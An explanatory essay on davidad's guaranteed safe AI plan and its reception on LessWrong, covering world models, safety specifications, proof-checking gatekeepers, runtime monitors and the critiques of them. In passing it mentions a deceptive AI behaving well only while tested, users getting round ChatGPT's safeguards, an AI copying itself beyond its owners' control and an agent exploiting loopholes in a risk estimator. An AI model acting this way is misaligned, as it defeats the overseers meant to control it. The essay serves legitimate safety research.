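# How LessWrong received davidad's alignment plan and guaranteed safe AI

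## What davidad proposed and who took which side

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety that let an AI system affect the world only after a separate program has shown, by a proof or a numerical bound, that the system will stay within agreed limits on harm. The program checks the system against a mathematical model of the world. One of the most ambitious plans of this kind comes from David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes online as davidad. He co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin, worked at Twitter and led a worm-emulation project at MIT. He later became the first director of Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, he is now the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped to run it since before its launch, directs it.

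Much of the argument about davidad's plan has taken place on LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum. LessWrong is a public forum of the rationalist community, whose members write about reasoning, decision-making and the dangers of advanced AI. The Alignment Forum is for technical work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want.

Davidad first outlined his plan in December 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which he labelled an early draft. On 19 April 2023 Gabin Kolly and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, a long explanation for people who had found the original hard to follow. Davidad proofread it. ARIA published his programme thesis in February 2024, and a month later he noted on the 2022 post that the thesis had largely superseded it. In May 2024 he and sixteen co-authors published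 *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the paper that gave the wider family of approaches the name "guaranteed safe AI". Joar Skalse, who led the drafting with him, announced it on the Alignment Forum on 17 May in a post with the same title.

### The plan, step by step

Davidad asked how to build an AI system that "helps us ethically end the acute risk period" without creating catastrophic risks of its own that would be worse than the status quo. The acute risk period is the time when somebody could build an uncontrollable AI and nobody could reliably prevent it. He took the phrase "open agency" from the researcher Eric Drexler. It describes many people and many AI services, each with a limited job, working together more like an organisation than like a single mind. In this design, learning about the world, planning and acting are separate, and people can inspect what passes between them.

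The first step is to build the world model. Language models that are close to human ability in most fields draft it piece by piece from existing science, and human experts review every piece, as programmers review each other's code. Kolly and Segerie compare the result to a combination of Google Earth, Grand Theft Auto and a spaceflight simulator. It has to describe the world at several scales, from quantum chemistry upwards, but only where the scale matters. Modelling a robot in a room requires no chemistry unless the robot is running a chemistry experiment, in which case the model must be able to predict whether the room will explode. The model keeps competing scientific theories side by side. A version-control system records each change, who has approved it and where the experts disagree. Some of the AI services look for sequences of events that the model permits and that a human would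 find very surprising.

Meanwhile, AI services that davidad calls elicitors help the stakeholders express their demands in the formal language of the model. One demand might be that the AI must not raise anybody's probability of dying. Most of the demands are prohibitions, because the aim is to avoid catastrophe rather than to capture everything people value, though a few have to describe the AI's job. Other elicitors look for outcomes that people would hate even though they satisfy every demand.

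Developers then train a policy, a rule that determines what the AI does given what it has observed so far. They use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, and run all the trials inside the world model. The simulator is designed to produce pessimistic versions of events. Training yields several policies, each based on a different weighting of the stakeholders' demands. A bargaining algorithm picks one that can't be improved for one stakeholder without making things worse for another. The stakeholders then decide whether to deploy it, by a vote or a similar process.

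Before they do, a verifier has to prove bounds on the policy's behaviour. It would use model checking, in which an algorithm works through everything a formal model allows to establish whether a property always holds, or how probable a violation is. For a model of this size the search would be enormous, so davidad wanted highly capable AI to guide it. He thought this was safe because the guidance can only change how long the search takes. A small, formally verified checker examines the finished proof, so a wrong hint cannot make a false statement pass. People need to understand the checker, but not the proof or the neural network that the proof is about.

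The policy that passes runs for a limited time, which davidad describes as a way to build "a shutdown timer" rather than a shutdown button. It works at a high level and gives small tasks to narrow AI agents, whose reward turns negative if they continue past their deadline. Kolly and Segerie give example limits of a week for the top-level policy and a minute for the narrow agents, while davidad had earlier suggested that the founding coalition might allow the top-level policy decades. When time is up, people can renew the policy, or delete it and go back to the earlier steps.

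The 2024 version keeps most of this. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) calls the checking apparatus a gatekeeper because it lets an AI's output reach the world only if that output passes verification. In his workflow diagram, the AI models that help write world models and specifications are kept to roughly human level, while the part that searches for proofs and trains the controller may be strongly superhuman. The demonstrations he had in mind, such as balancing an electricity grid or running a supply chain, were modest compared with ending the acute risk period.

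### Four hypotheses

In 2022 davidad listed four hypotheses and wrote that the plan would work if they were true. Kolly and Segerie organised their discussion around the same four.

The scientific sufficiency hypothesis is that people and AI can build a world model accurate enough about the things that matter for ending the acute risk period, and that a group of humans can fully understand this model the way they understand existing science. Kolly and Segerie add that the model must also be efficient enough to train a policy on. They report that davidad thinks the project would be one of humanity's largest scientific undertakings but would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

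Deontic sufficiency is the claim that the demands can be a list of features of the future that humans can understand. It holds that keeping all of these features close to zero would make human survival very likely, and that there is some way to do this with existing science. Such a list would be much less than a complete account of human values.

The model-checking feasibility hypothesis is that developers could train policies about which an algorithm can prove useful bounds, soon enough that the companies and governments involved would benefit from switching to the method. Kolly and Segerie point to rapid progress, with the best techniques able to verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million by 2022. For agents trained by reinforcement learning, however, model checking still worked only in simple environments.

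The thesis davidad felt most confident about is time-bounded optimization, the claim that developers can set time limits in training so that even a very capable agent avoids lock-in. Lock-in means fixing the world in a state that people cannot later change.

He also argued that if any one of the hypotheses is false, people will find out before deployment, because the model will not get built or the proof will not go through. The attempt would then be "a flop rather than a catastrophe".

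### Why the plan uses infra-Bayesianism

Bayesian modellers normally give each competing theory a probability and average over the theories. For some questions, though, nobody can defend any particular probability. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. Kolly and Segerie give the example of financial markets, where a standard formula handles everyday price movements well, but a careful analyst must still allow for a kind of crash that has never happened.

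Infra-Bayesianism, a theory associated with the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, deals with this by keeping a whole set of probability distributions and judging each policy by the one under which it does worst. Suppose that two theories of how a solvent spreads through a river give a proposed factory a 0.1% and a 2% chance of poisoning a town, and that the agreed limit is 1%. A Bayesian who puts 90% on the milder theory arrives at an average of 0.29% and approves the factory. Under the worst-case rule the relevant figure is 2%, and the factory fails. In symbols, if 𝒞 is the set of distributions and H is the harmful event, a policy π passes only when

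max over P in 𝒞 of P(H | π) ≤ p.

Within each distribution, outcomes still have ordinary probabilities, so the rule does not require a policy to survive every physically possible accident, which no policy could. One commenter under the 2022 post described the hope behind this approach, which is that for any policy with a hidden harmful effect, some model in the set would expose the harm and the proof would fail, while reasonable policies would still pass.

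In a footnote, davidad said he mostly meant credal sets, an older idea mathematicians have rediscovered several times. A credal set is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. He did not want to use Kosoy's more far-reaching theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, for this purpose because he expected policies based on it to violate conservative safety rules. The approach covers possibilities that people have thought of but cannot assign a probability to, though, as Kolly and Segerie acknowledge, it does not help with those nobody has thought of.

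### Why not train, inspect or test the AI instead?

Kolly and Segerie name two assumptions that motivate the plan. The first is that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers people rate highly, will not be enough to align language models. The second is that nobody will achieve the most ambitious goal of interpretability research, which is to reverse-engineer an arbitrary neural network well enough to trust it. They write that building an understandable world model step by step would be easier.

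On interpretability, davidad accepted that no one will ever fully understand a useful network. But he thought people could discard the parts of a world model they did not understand and use the rest, which they could not do with a policy. In Go, for example, the rules are simple, but the best programs are far beyond what any human can explain. He therefore proposed that people understand the world model and a machine check the policy.

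Testing has a different weakness, which the 2024 thesis sets out. An evaluator puts a finite set of questions to an AI and estimates how often the answers are unsafe. A bad answer shows that there is a problem. A clean result gives little assurance, because users will phrase things in ways the evaluator did not try and will connect the AI to other software in ways the evaluator did not foresee. Red-teaming, in which skilled people try to provoke bad behaviour, has the same gap, and it also takes a lot of human time. What Dalrymple wanted was a statement about an infinite set I of possible starting conditions C:

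for every C in I, P(the AI's course of action is unsafe | C) ≤ p.

According to the 2024 paper, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A deceptive system might also recognise a test and behave well until it ended. davidad responded that a proof covers behaviour whatever its cause, so it would rule out violations of the specification, whether they came from deception or innocent malfunction.

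He intended his plan as an interim measure. When asked, he said he would prefer to build AI that people could trust as a virtuous moral agent, but he feared that such work would not succeed before somebody built artificial general intelligence.

### From one plan to a family

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) kept three components of the plan. A world model is a mathematical description of how an AI's outputs would affect the world. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and they add that society should ideally decide this through collective deliberation. A verifier produces a checkable proof or bound showing that the AI meets the specification within the world model. The world model is needed because harm depends on the effects of outputs, and without one a verifier could only establish which outputs follow which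 inputs. Developers can build the AI itself in any way, and it may remain a black box.

The definition also requires the world model to cover, and if feasible overapproximate, every future effect that bears on the specification. Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, uses temperature as an example. A model that predicts only that the temperature will stay below 50 doesn't give an exact figure, but it can still be correct. A sound overapproximation may be imprecise in the same way, but it includes everything the real system can do, which matters more than precision for safety proofs.

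Each component comes in grades, according to how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Component | Weakest | Some levels in between | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | No explicit model | 1: a trained black-box simulator; 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited; 4: models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | No model needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
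| Safety specification (0–7) | None | 2: rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets; 3: hand-written formal rules for a few limited properties; 5: AI-written rules whose parts humans have all audited | A complete encoding of everything humans might want |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 2: a standard set of tests; 6: a method that would cover every input if it ran for ever; 8: a method that shows how much it has covered after a finite time; 9: a sound upper bound on the probability of failure | A sound bound with a proof short enough for humans to read |

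davidad's own proposal, with experts auditing what AI has drafted, matches the description of level 3 for world models. Dalrymple and colleagues hold that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, and they allow a single system to mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors, for example, and a looser one of the people around it.

The guarantees also differ in kind. Ammann distinguishes a yes-or-no proof (two subsystems will never run at the same time) from a proof of a bound (there is at most a 1% chance that a component will exceed 15°C). A still weaker guarantee is a proof that an estimate will converge on the right bound as computation grows, which doesn't establish how far off the estimate is today. The 2022 plan needed all its parts to work on a model of much of the world, whereas the 2024 paper also counts narrower products, such as AI that translates code with a proof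 that the new program does what the old one did.

### Who stands where

The supporters include davidad's co-authors, among them the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Ammann, who defends the approach as worth serious investment without predicting that it will succeed. On LessWrong, simeon c (2024) called the plan the most credible alternative to scaling up today's language models in *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*. Kolly and Segerie were both sympathetic and wary in their 2023 explanation, whose conclusion begins "This plan is crazy". Among the sceptics, Ammann singles out Andrew Dickson, who argued that proofs about a simplified model are not guarantees about the world, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave a talk titled *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Dickson's post had 135 points on LessWrong's *Guaranteed Safe AI* page against 67 for Skalse's announcement, though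 readers there also vote for arguments they merely find interesting. Others wanted something weaker, including one of the two people who wrote the 2023 explanation, who later suggested that the plan might "decay gracefully" into constructability, which gives up formal verification and has AI write systems by ordinary software engineering methods. A commenter on the original post wanted to begin with simulated worlds far simpler than ours, and davidad agreed. ARIA's programme has itself become narrower. In its second thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before and made cybersecurity the first application.

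## Can a world model be trusted enough to bound harm?

The proof that a gatekeeper checks is a proof about a world model, and it limits harm in the real world only to the extent that the model is right. Suppose that every model in the set gives a proposed action a probability of harm of at most ε, and that there is a probability δ that reality matches none of them. The models give no information about what happens in that case, so a cautious calculation counts it as certain harm. The total risk is then at most

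(1 − δ)ε + δ.

Suppose three models put the probability of harm at 0.2%, 0.6% and 1%, so the worst case is 1%. If there is a 5% chance that all three are wrong, the bound rises to 0.95 × 1% + 5% = 5.95%. Most of that comes from doubt about the models, which a better proof would not reduce. Developers can widen the set of models so that reality is less likely to fall outside it, which lowers δ but tends to raise ε. For example, if they add a cautious model that gives a 30% probability of harm, the worst case becomes 30%, and a 1% threshold blocks the action.

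The example also makes the favorable assumption that δ can be quantified. Where the uncertainty is Knightian, nobody can defend 5% over 1% or 20%, and we can conclude only that the risk is at most 1% if one of the models is right.

Dalrymple and colleagues deal with model error in a footnote. If the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most q, a policy proved safe for n steps has at least a (1 − q)ⁿ chance of staying within the specification. Over a thousand steps, that bound is 99.9% if q is one in a million and about 37% if q is one in a thousand, which helps explain why davidad wanted time limits. Dalrymple and colleagues take q as given, but most of the argument on LessWrong has been about whether anyone could know it.

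### Zero-days and quantum chemistry

In a comment on Kolly and Segerie's explanation, Fabien tested the idea on a very modest requirement, a screen that reliably shows which Python program a computer is running. An AI could tamper with the display by exploiting a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. Fabien asked whether the world model would have to contain every zero-day, or whether engineers would have to verify all the software and hardware. Fabien added that if verified computers cost much more than ordinary ones, davidad's claim that the whole project would be cheaper than the Large Hadron Collider was unlikely to be right.

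One commenter pointed to abstract interpretation, which analyses programs by overapproximating what they can do. It takes less computation than exact analysis, but it sometimes fails to confirm that a safe program is safe. Another commenter suggested that the model needn't find the flaw, because training would penalise any action for which the model could not confidently rule out an exploit. The AI would then learn to prefer simple actions that are easy to verify. Fabien agreed that judging one action is easier than certifying a whole codebase, but doubted that any foreseeable method would raise few enough false alarms to leave the AI useful. In the formula, penalising actions this way keeps δ small by accepting a large ε for anything unusual.

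In a later discussion, a commenter who likes verified software pointed out that engineers can prove a program will never run two motors in opposite directions at once. It is much harder to prove that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server, because the model would have to include every system the program might reach. Fabien's objection therefore has little force against a closed system designed for verification, but it is a strong objection when an AI has an ordinary internet connection.

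Kolly and Segerie had written that the world model "only" needs to cover quantum chemistry and the levels above it, but a commenter with years of experience in quantum chemistry simulation objected to the "only". In 2023, simulating a cube of material one nanometre wide could take days on hundreds of processor cores, and simulations couldn't reliably predict whether a material would be a superconductor. If a superintelligent AI designed a nanomachine that depended on a subtle physical effect, the world model would have to capture that effect too. The commenter did not think this ruled out the plan, since the AI could provide recipes with predicted results and people could run the experiments under strict containment. Another commenter expected a specialised program to handle the chemistry, as AlphaFold had done for protein shapes.

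The chemist's point matters most for AI that does new science at very small scales, because elsewhere the plan can leave the chemistry out.

### How much does the model have to predict?

A sceptical commenter on the forum post announcing the paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues generalised Fabien's example. The commenter argued that being conservative doesn't help much, because even a cautious world model has to distinguish zero-days from safe code, or nobody could ever run any code. Telling them apart probably takes nearly as much intelligence as the AI has. And if the model is so detailed that running it takes a lot of compute, the commenter added, proving anything about its predictions will be even harder.

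Skalse replied that the model only has to predict the variables in the safety specification well, and only for outputs that the AI might produce, so it does not have to predict as well as the AI. The sceptic answered that those variables can depend on anything that happens along the way, so predicting them may be as hard as predicting the world. Skalse thought this depended on the specification. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the Earth's climate, and cryptographers can prove a protocol secure, under stated assumptions, without predicting the people who use it. A proof that an AI will never send messages outside a trusted channel might be similar.

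The sceptic was happy to use such proofs but pointed out that conventional tools already provide them. The sceptic wanted to know whether a world model would let people check things they can't check today. A fully understandable model with the abilities of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would not, so the world model would have to be either much smarter or good at very different things. Skalse chose the second option, a model that is "narrow but deep". For example, a detailed model of the human body could show whether a chemical is dangerous to swallow, which would be enough to check an AI that designs drugs, even if the AI knew a great deal that the model left out.

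In his best example, developers want to be sure that nobody can beat their chess program in n moves or fewer. They could ask people to try, and train the program on its defeats, but the testers might miss a winning strategy. Alternatively, they could train a second network to predict only the rules. The rules are much easier to learn than good play, and ordinary statistics can bound the share of positions and moves the network gets wrong. The developers could then prove that, under the learned rules, no opponent can win within n moves. During play, they could compare each move with the network's predictions and stop the game if there was a mismatch.

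This shows that a checker can know much less than the system it checks. But, as Skalse acknowledged, the program might exploit errors in the learned rules. A network that is wrong about one position in a million is very reliable if positions come up at random, but much less so if a strong player steers towards the ones it gets wrong. A small average error therefore doesn't make δ small for a plan chosen by a capable AI. Chess also has a short, closed list of rules, so a proof can cover every legal reply without predicting the opponent. Engineers can try to build something equally closed for the trusted channel. The sceptic's argument applies to specifications such as "no human comes to harm", which an AI could violate in any number of ways.

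### Mars landers, viruses and table tennis

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued from engineering practice. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that the software on the Perseverance Mars lander would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk to software, so such a proof doesn't address the rest. Self-driving cars also lack a proof that they won't crash, although one would be worth a lot of money.

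Dickson also argued that a perfect model is useless without data about the world's initial state. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. He thought that predicting precisely what a new virus would do would require simulating a whole body of 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, a leading research team had simulated twenty minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell.

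In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann grants that every guarantee is about a model, but argues that a sound overapproximation can start from a range of possible states instead of exact data. She writes that showing a virus can't infect people requires checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius, to see whether any pair would let the virus in. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it avoids simulating a body. This is a good answer for infection, but it doesn't cover every danger from synthetic DNA. Dickson had mentioned that somebody might use gene-editing tools to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell, and the test would miss this because an overapproximation is sound only for the routes to harm that its builders included.

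Her example from robotics is less convincing. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, so the researchers replaced it with an abstraction using three extra springs. This was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but Ammann notes that the abstraction has no certified error bound. The robot is evidence that a crude model can be useful, but a safety proof needs a model whose errors have a known limit.

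She therefore adds a runtime monitor, which compares incoming data with the model's predictions and switches to a more cautious controller when they diverge. In one such design, a capable controller may act only while a simple backup could still return the system to safety. The verifier then needs to check only about two steps ahead, which also addresses Dickson's worry that guarantees would hold only for short periods. This is ordinary good engineering for a robot or a power station, but it does much less against harms that are already irreversible when they show up in the data, such as an AI copying itself to a computer outside its owners' control.

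Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher and one of the 2024 paper's co-authors, accepted most of Dickson's specific points but disagreed about what follows from them. He wrote that people don't have to verify existing systems because they can design new ones that can be verified. He added that physicists already have a complete theory of everything in ordinary experience. Another commenter doubted that this helps, because engineers can't derive the behaviour of most materials from fundamental physics. They use approximations that work locally, check them by experiment, and overbuild to allow for what they haven't modelled. When someone asked Omohundro whether he really meant to prove that a brain-like system would always act safely, he made a far more modest and plausible claim than the one Dickson had attacked. He said he was concerned with infrastructure, meaning software, cryptography and hardware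 that a specified class of attackers could not break.

### "Moved it around a bit"

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing program, has made the bluntest case against world models. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said that advocates who propose a world model, a specification and a verifier have not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because they now have to convince people that the model matches the world. He would rather they list the dangers and ask directly how each could happen.

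He also said that nobody can usefully verify the billions of numbers inside a modern neural network. Ammann largely agreed, but replied that the proofs concern the world model, which might contain small networks but nothing of that size. In a comment on the talk, Omohundro said the large network can do any computation, provided it delivers a proof with its solution and a gatekeeper checks the proof. These answers work for AI that submits designs or plans, but they are harder to apply to davidad's 2022 plan, in which the verifier has to bound the behaviour of a trained policy.

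Hatfield-Dodds was especially scathing about a proposal by Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark for machines that synthesise only DNA proved safe for humans. He thought it would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answered that they had never intended the machine to work out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would write a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. This removes biology from the proof, but it also rules out every sequence the board has not considered.

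In a comment under Ammann's defence, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that anyone could build sound overapproximations tight enough to mean anything. He considered runtime monitoring an excellent idea, but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That second remark is too quick, because a proof that depends on a model is worth more if something checks the model while the system runs. Aircraft engineers use both proofs and runtime checks. His objection to overapproximations is more serious, because Ammann's case depends on them and neither of her main examples settles the matter. The virus test is a sketch, and the robot has no certified bound. Hatfield-Dodds said he wanted a working demonstration and that more papers would not persuade him.

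### A bound learned from data

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a machine could learn from data which models to take seriously and still offer a guarantee. They imagine a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world, though nobody knows which. Averaging their opinions may drown out the one correct warning, as in the factory example, but if the committee always follows its most pessimistic member, it may never do anything. The compromise is to follow the most pessimistic member whose theory is still plausible given the evidence.

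In the mathematics, the machine begins with a list of theories, each with a prior probability P(τ). Every theory τ predicts both what the machine will observe and how likely harm is. After observing data D, the machine updates by Bayes' rule:

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) · P(D | τ).

One theory on the list, τ*, is the true one. If the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the probability of τ* approaches 1 as data accumulate. The machine can then multiply each theory's probability by the chance of harm it predicts and take the theory with the highest product. After enough data, the chance of harm predicted by that theory is at least as high as the true chance. The theorem doesn't determine how much data is enough.

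An agent that acts on the world changes what it sees next, so its observations are not independent. For this case the proof uses the fact that, when τ* generates the data, the expected value of 1/P(τ* | D) never rises. It follows that, for any small number η, there is a probability of at least 1 − η that P(τ* | D) never falls below η · P(τ*). Next, the machine ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those above it. That combined probability can't exceed 1. So if α is smaller than η · P(τ*), the true theory stays in the set, and with a probability of at least 1 − η the following holds at all times:

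P(harm | x, τ*, D) ≤ max over the kept theories τ of P(harm | x, τ, D),

where x is the situation and the proposed action.

This quantifies one part of δ. η bounds the chance that misleading evidence pushes the true theory out of the set, but not the chance that the true theory was never among the theories considered. Choosing α also requires a lower bound on the true theory's prior probability, which is easy to find in a toy problem but not in the real world.

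Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions and learns their rewards, but any reward above a certain level causes an explosion and ends the game. The rewards depended on a hidden string of ten bits, so there were only 1,024 possible theories. If η is 5%, the theorem still requires an α below about 0.00005. With α near zero, explosions were rare, but the guardrail rejected almost every action and the agent earned little. With α near 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and explosions were common. In between, the guardrail did about as well as a plain Bayesian average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The guarantee is genuine, but even with so few theories, the agent had to give up most of its reward to get it. Bengio and colleagues list over-caution first among their open problems. Another is that an agent might learn to exploit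 loopholes in the component that estimates the risk.

A 2026 note on LessWrong, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, focuses on the assumption that the true theory is on the list. Confirming this for an AI in the open world would require showing that its world model is adequate, which is close to what the guarantee was supposed to provide. The note calls the two "co-circular". Bengio and colleagues explain that when the assumption fails, the learner can still converge on the theories closest to the truth if the data are independent, so the note goes too far in saying that the result has no approximate fallback. But this fallback is limited, because a theory can be the closest overall and still be badly wrong about a rare catastrophe.

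### Do Bayesian methods help in unfamiliar situations?

Before that paper appeared, Skalse and the sceptic had debated the Bayesian approach. Skalse argued that many AI failures happen when a system that did well in training meets something new. A network meant to tell types of tank apart learns to tell day from night, and an agent meant to collect coins learns to move right. In each case several patterns fit the training data, and the system commits to the wrong one. A Bayesian learner keeps the alternatives, so it should at least detect when they disagree.

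The sceptic doubted that this would happen in practice. If the Bayesian learner has the same prior as neural networks, its plausible theories will include many networks with the same false pattern, and the result will resemble training several networks and comparing their answers. If some other prior is better, developers could push ordinary training towards it. The sceptic also worried less about confused systems than about ones that understand a situation well and don't report what they know.

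Skalse conceded that with the same prior the two methods would behave alike in the limit, and said that he had been sceptical himself until he talked to Bengio. He still thought that an explicitly Bayesian method might need less computation, make theorems easier to prove, or have a prior that people could read. The sceptic also asked how a system that is conservative over a million models could ever act, and Skalse had a good answer. Someone who picks a random building can't guess its floor plan but can be almost sure that it has a door, and many safety questions need only that kind of general knowledge.

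The later theorem provides a definite use for the Bayesian probabilities, which the sceptic had said was missing. It doesn't resolve the objection about priors, because if every plausible theory on the list shares the same mistake, taking the most pessimistic one won't reveal it.

### Narrow systems and general ones

Dalrymple and colleagues have two broader replies to people who think the world is too complicated to model. The first is that any plan for safe AI relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model merely makes them explicit. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks testing avoids the problem, but it does not show that the assumptions are reliable enough to support a numerical bound on harm. The second is that an AI could threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But, as sceptics fear, such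 a model might exist only inside the AI, in a form that nobody can audit.

People are the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both understandable and highly accurate, because such a model would amount to artificial general intelligence. They propose to give each person a set of possible behaviours and require the proof to hold for all of them. That works well for a railway crossing, where the model need only assume that a pedestrian may step out at any moment. For an AI that talks to people, the set would have to include anything the AI might persuade them to do, and the bound on harm would soon be too high for the AI to be allowed to do much.

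Ammann accepts such limits. She recommends the approach for fields with solid science and little chaos, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots. In those fields the defenders have the stronger argument, because the relevant variables are few, a monitor can catch many errors in time, and engineers can often redesign the system to make it easier to model. For a general agent with many ways to affect the world, nobody in these exchanges has shown how to make δ small without making ε large. Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when asked whether the approach is feasible, and about the dangers of powerful AI in general when asked why it matters. Ammann answers that even narrow uses could protect power grids, water supplies and software from a dangerous AI that no gatekeeper controls.

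## Can harm be specified without blocking useful work?

A perfect world model could predict every consequence of an AI's plan, but people would still have to write a safety specification, in the model's vocabulary, that defines which consequences are harmful. If they leave out a kind of harm, a plan that causes it can pass verification with a flawless proof, while a specification that forbids too much would rule out every useful plan.

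Davidad hoped that a short list of prohibitions would be enough. In August 2023, in *A list of core AI safety problems*, he proposed specifying the absence of a catastrophe and perhaps a few limited jobs, such as supplying clean water. *Safety First*, a post that collects his statements, treats avoiding disaster and getting everything we want as goals that may be separable. Davidad commented that he endorsed the post, since it was mostly quotations from him.

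### Decibels and boundaries

In Davidad's simplest example, somebody who knows nothing about music can still protect an audience's hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. Kolly and Segerie report that he thought rules like this could keep people safe for a few weeks, until somebody found a better solution. They warn that it could be risky to rely on a partial list of such rules for decades while the AI has so much influence. This is a problem for the 2022 outline, which allowed for a top-level policy running that long.

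Most harms are more varied than noise. For these davidad wanted rules against crossing boundaries, which he would represent as Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from its surroundings, as a membrane does for a living cell. Once we know the state of the blanket, facts about the outside carry no further information about the inside:

P(inside, outside | blanket) = P(inside | blanket) · P(outside | blanket).

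People have boundaries too. A specification can forbid the AI from breaking through them, and it doesn't need to define what makes a life go well. Davidad thought such rules would work against violence and pandemics, where the harm comes from outside. They probably would not let the AI prevent deaths from cancer, because the AI would have to cross the boundary to treat a disease that develops inside it. He accepted this limit because he was aiming only for human survival.

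However, a surgeon and an attacker both cut through skin, and only the surgeon has the person's consent. Developers could add an exception for consent, but they would then have to define it and rule out consent that the AI had obtained by manipulation.

### Paralysis and lock-in

A 2024 exchange under Skalse's announcement on the Alignment Forum began with influence on minds. Joe Collman argued that boundaries were achievable but clearly not sufficient, because they don't separate the mental influences people want from those they don't (*All of Joe Collman's Comments + Replies*). He asked what specification would let an AI radically change his ideas without driving him insane. Good arguments and manipulative ones both reach him through his eyes and ears. He suspected that an adequate specification would not be much easier to find than a full account of human values, in which case davidad's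 shortcut would save little work.

Collman also doubted that caution could make up for a poor specification. Developers who aren't sure which specification is right can keep several and require the AI to be conservative with respect to all of them. He expected this to produce either an AI that does nothing or one that locks the world into whichever path looks least harmful. That path may not be a good one, because the specifications describe only what to avoid, and a requirement to avoid traffic deaths, for example, would be met if nobody travelled.

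davidad conceded a lot on the question of AI's influence over people's minds. He thought that until somebody solves the full problem of values, highly capable AI should influence minds only through the results of jobs people have agreed to give it. General-purpose chatbots that capable would therefore have to wait. He didn't think world-changing economic growth required them, since people could agree on specifications for narrow uses instead.

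Davidad also agreed that an AI that does nothing is the most likely way for the approach to fail. But he thought developers could specify some valuable and ambitious tasks without causing paralysis. His example was robots that install solar panels without damaging animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures, and that talk to people only through a highly structured script. The example is good partly because the script avoids the problem of persuasion by removing open conversation. He acknowledged that such tasks might not end the acute risk period, which was the original plan's purpose.

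He thought lock-in would be a danger only if the framework handled causality or decision theory differently from the way he hoped. An AI that forces the world down one path makes the future much more predictable than safety requires, and its training objective can penalise the excess. To calculate the penalty, take the futures that the world model predicts, keep those in which the AI's goal comes true, and call their distribution Q. If P is the distribution of futures when the AI acts, the penalty is the divergence

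D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x) / Q(x)),

where the sum runs over the possible futures x. Suppose a town wants clean water, and the mayor wins re-election in half of the futures in which the town gets it. An AI that supplies the water and also makes the mayor's victory certain incurs a penalty of one bit. If it fixes ten independent matters of this kind, the penalty is ten bits. As a fail-safe, davidad proposed time-bounded utility functions, which give the AI no reason to care about what happens after a set date.

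Collman called the penalty "a two-edged sword", because people want many things the specification doesn't mention to remain very likely. The formula penalizes an AI for settling what happens, whether or not people want it settled. For example, if the town's school stays open in 90% of the futures with clean water, an AI that makes sure it stays open incurs a penalty of about 0.15 bits.

He also asked whether time limits would remove any guarantee about what happens afterwards. An AI could meet every requirement until its deadline but leave behind something that does damage a year later. Developers could extend the prohibitions past the date when the AI's reward stops. But then the verifier would have to predict further ahead, which short time limits were partly meant to avoid.

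### One catastrophe in a thousand years

In *A list of core AI safety problems*, davidad aimed for a guaranteed limit on the probability of catastrophe. He did not expect anyone to know enough about the world to prove that an unlucky coincidence would never cause one. In the exchange with Collman, he gave one catastrophic event per millennium as an example of a reasonable threshold.

This works out at about 0.1% a year, or 9.5% over a century. If an AI takes a million actions a year and the yearly risk budget is divided equally among them, each action may carry a risk of at most one in a billion. This holds even if the risks are connected, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Nobody could confirm such a figure by ordinary testing, because 95% confidence would require about three billion trials without a failure.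 A proof could establish it, but only relative to a world model, and uncertainty about the model counts against the same budget.

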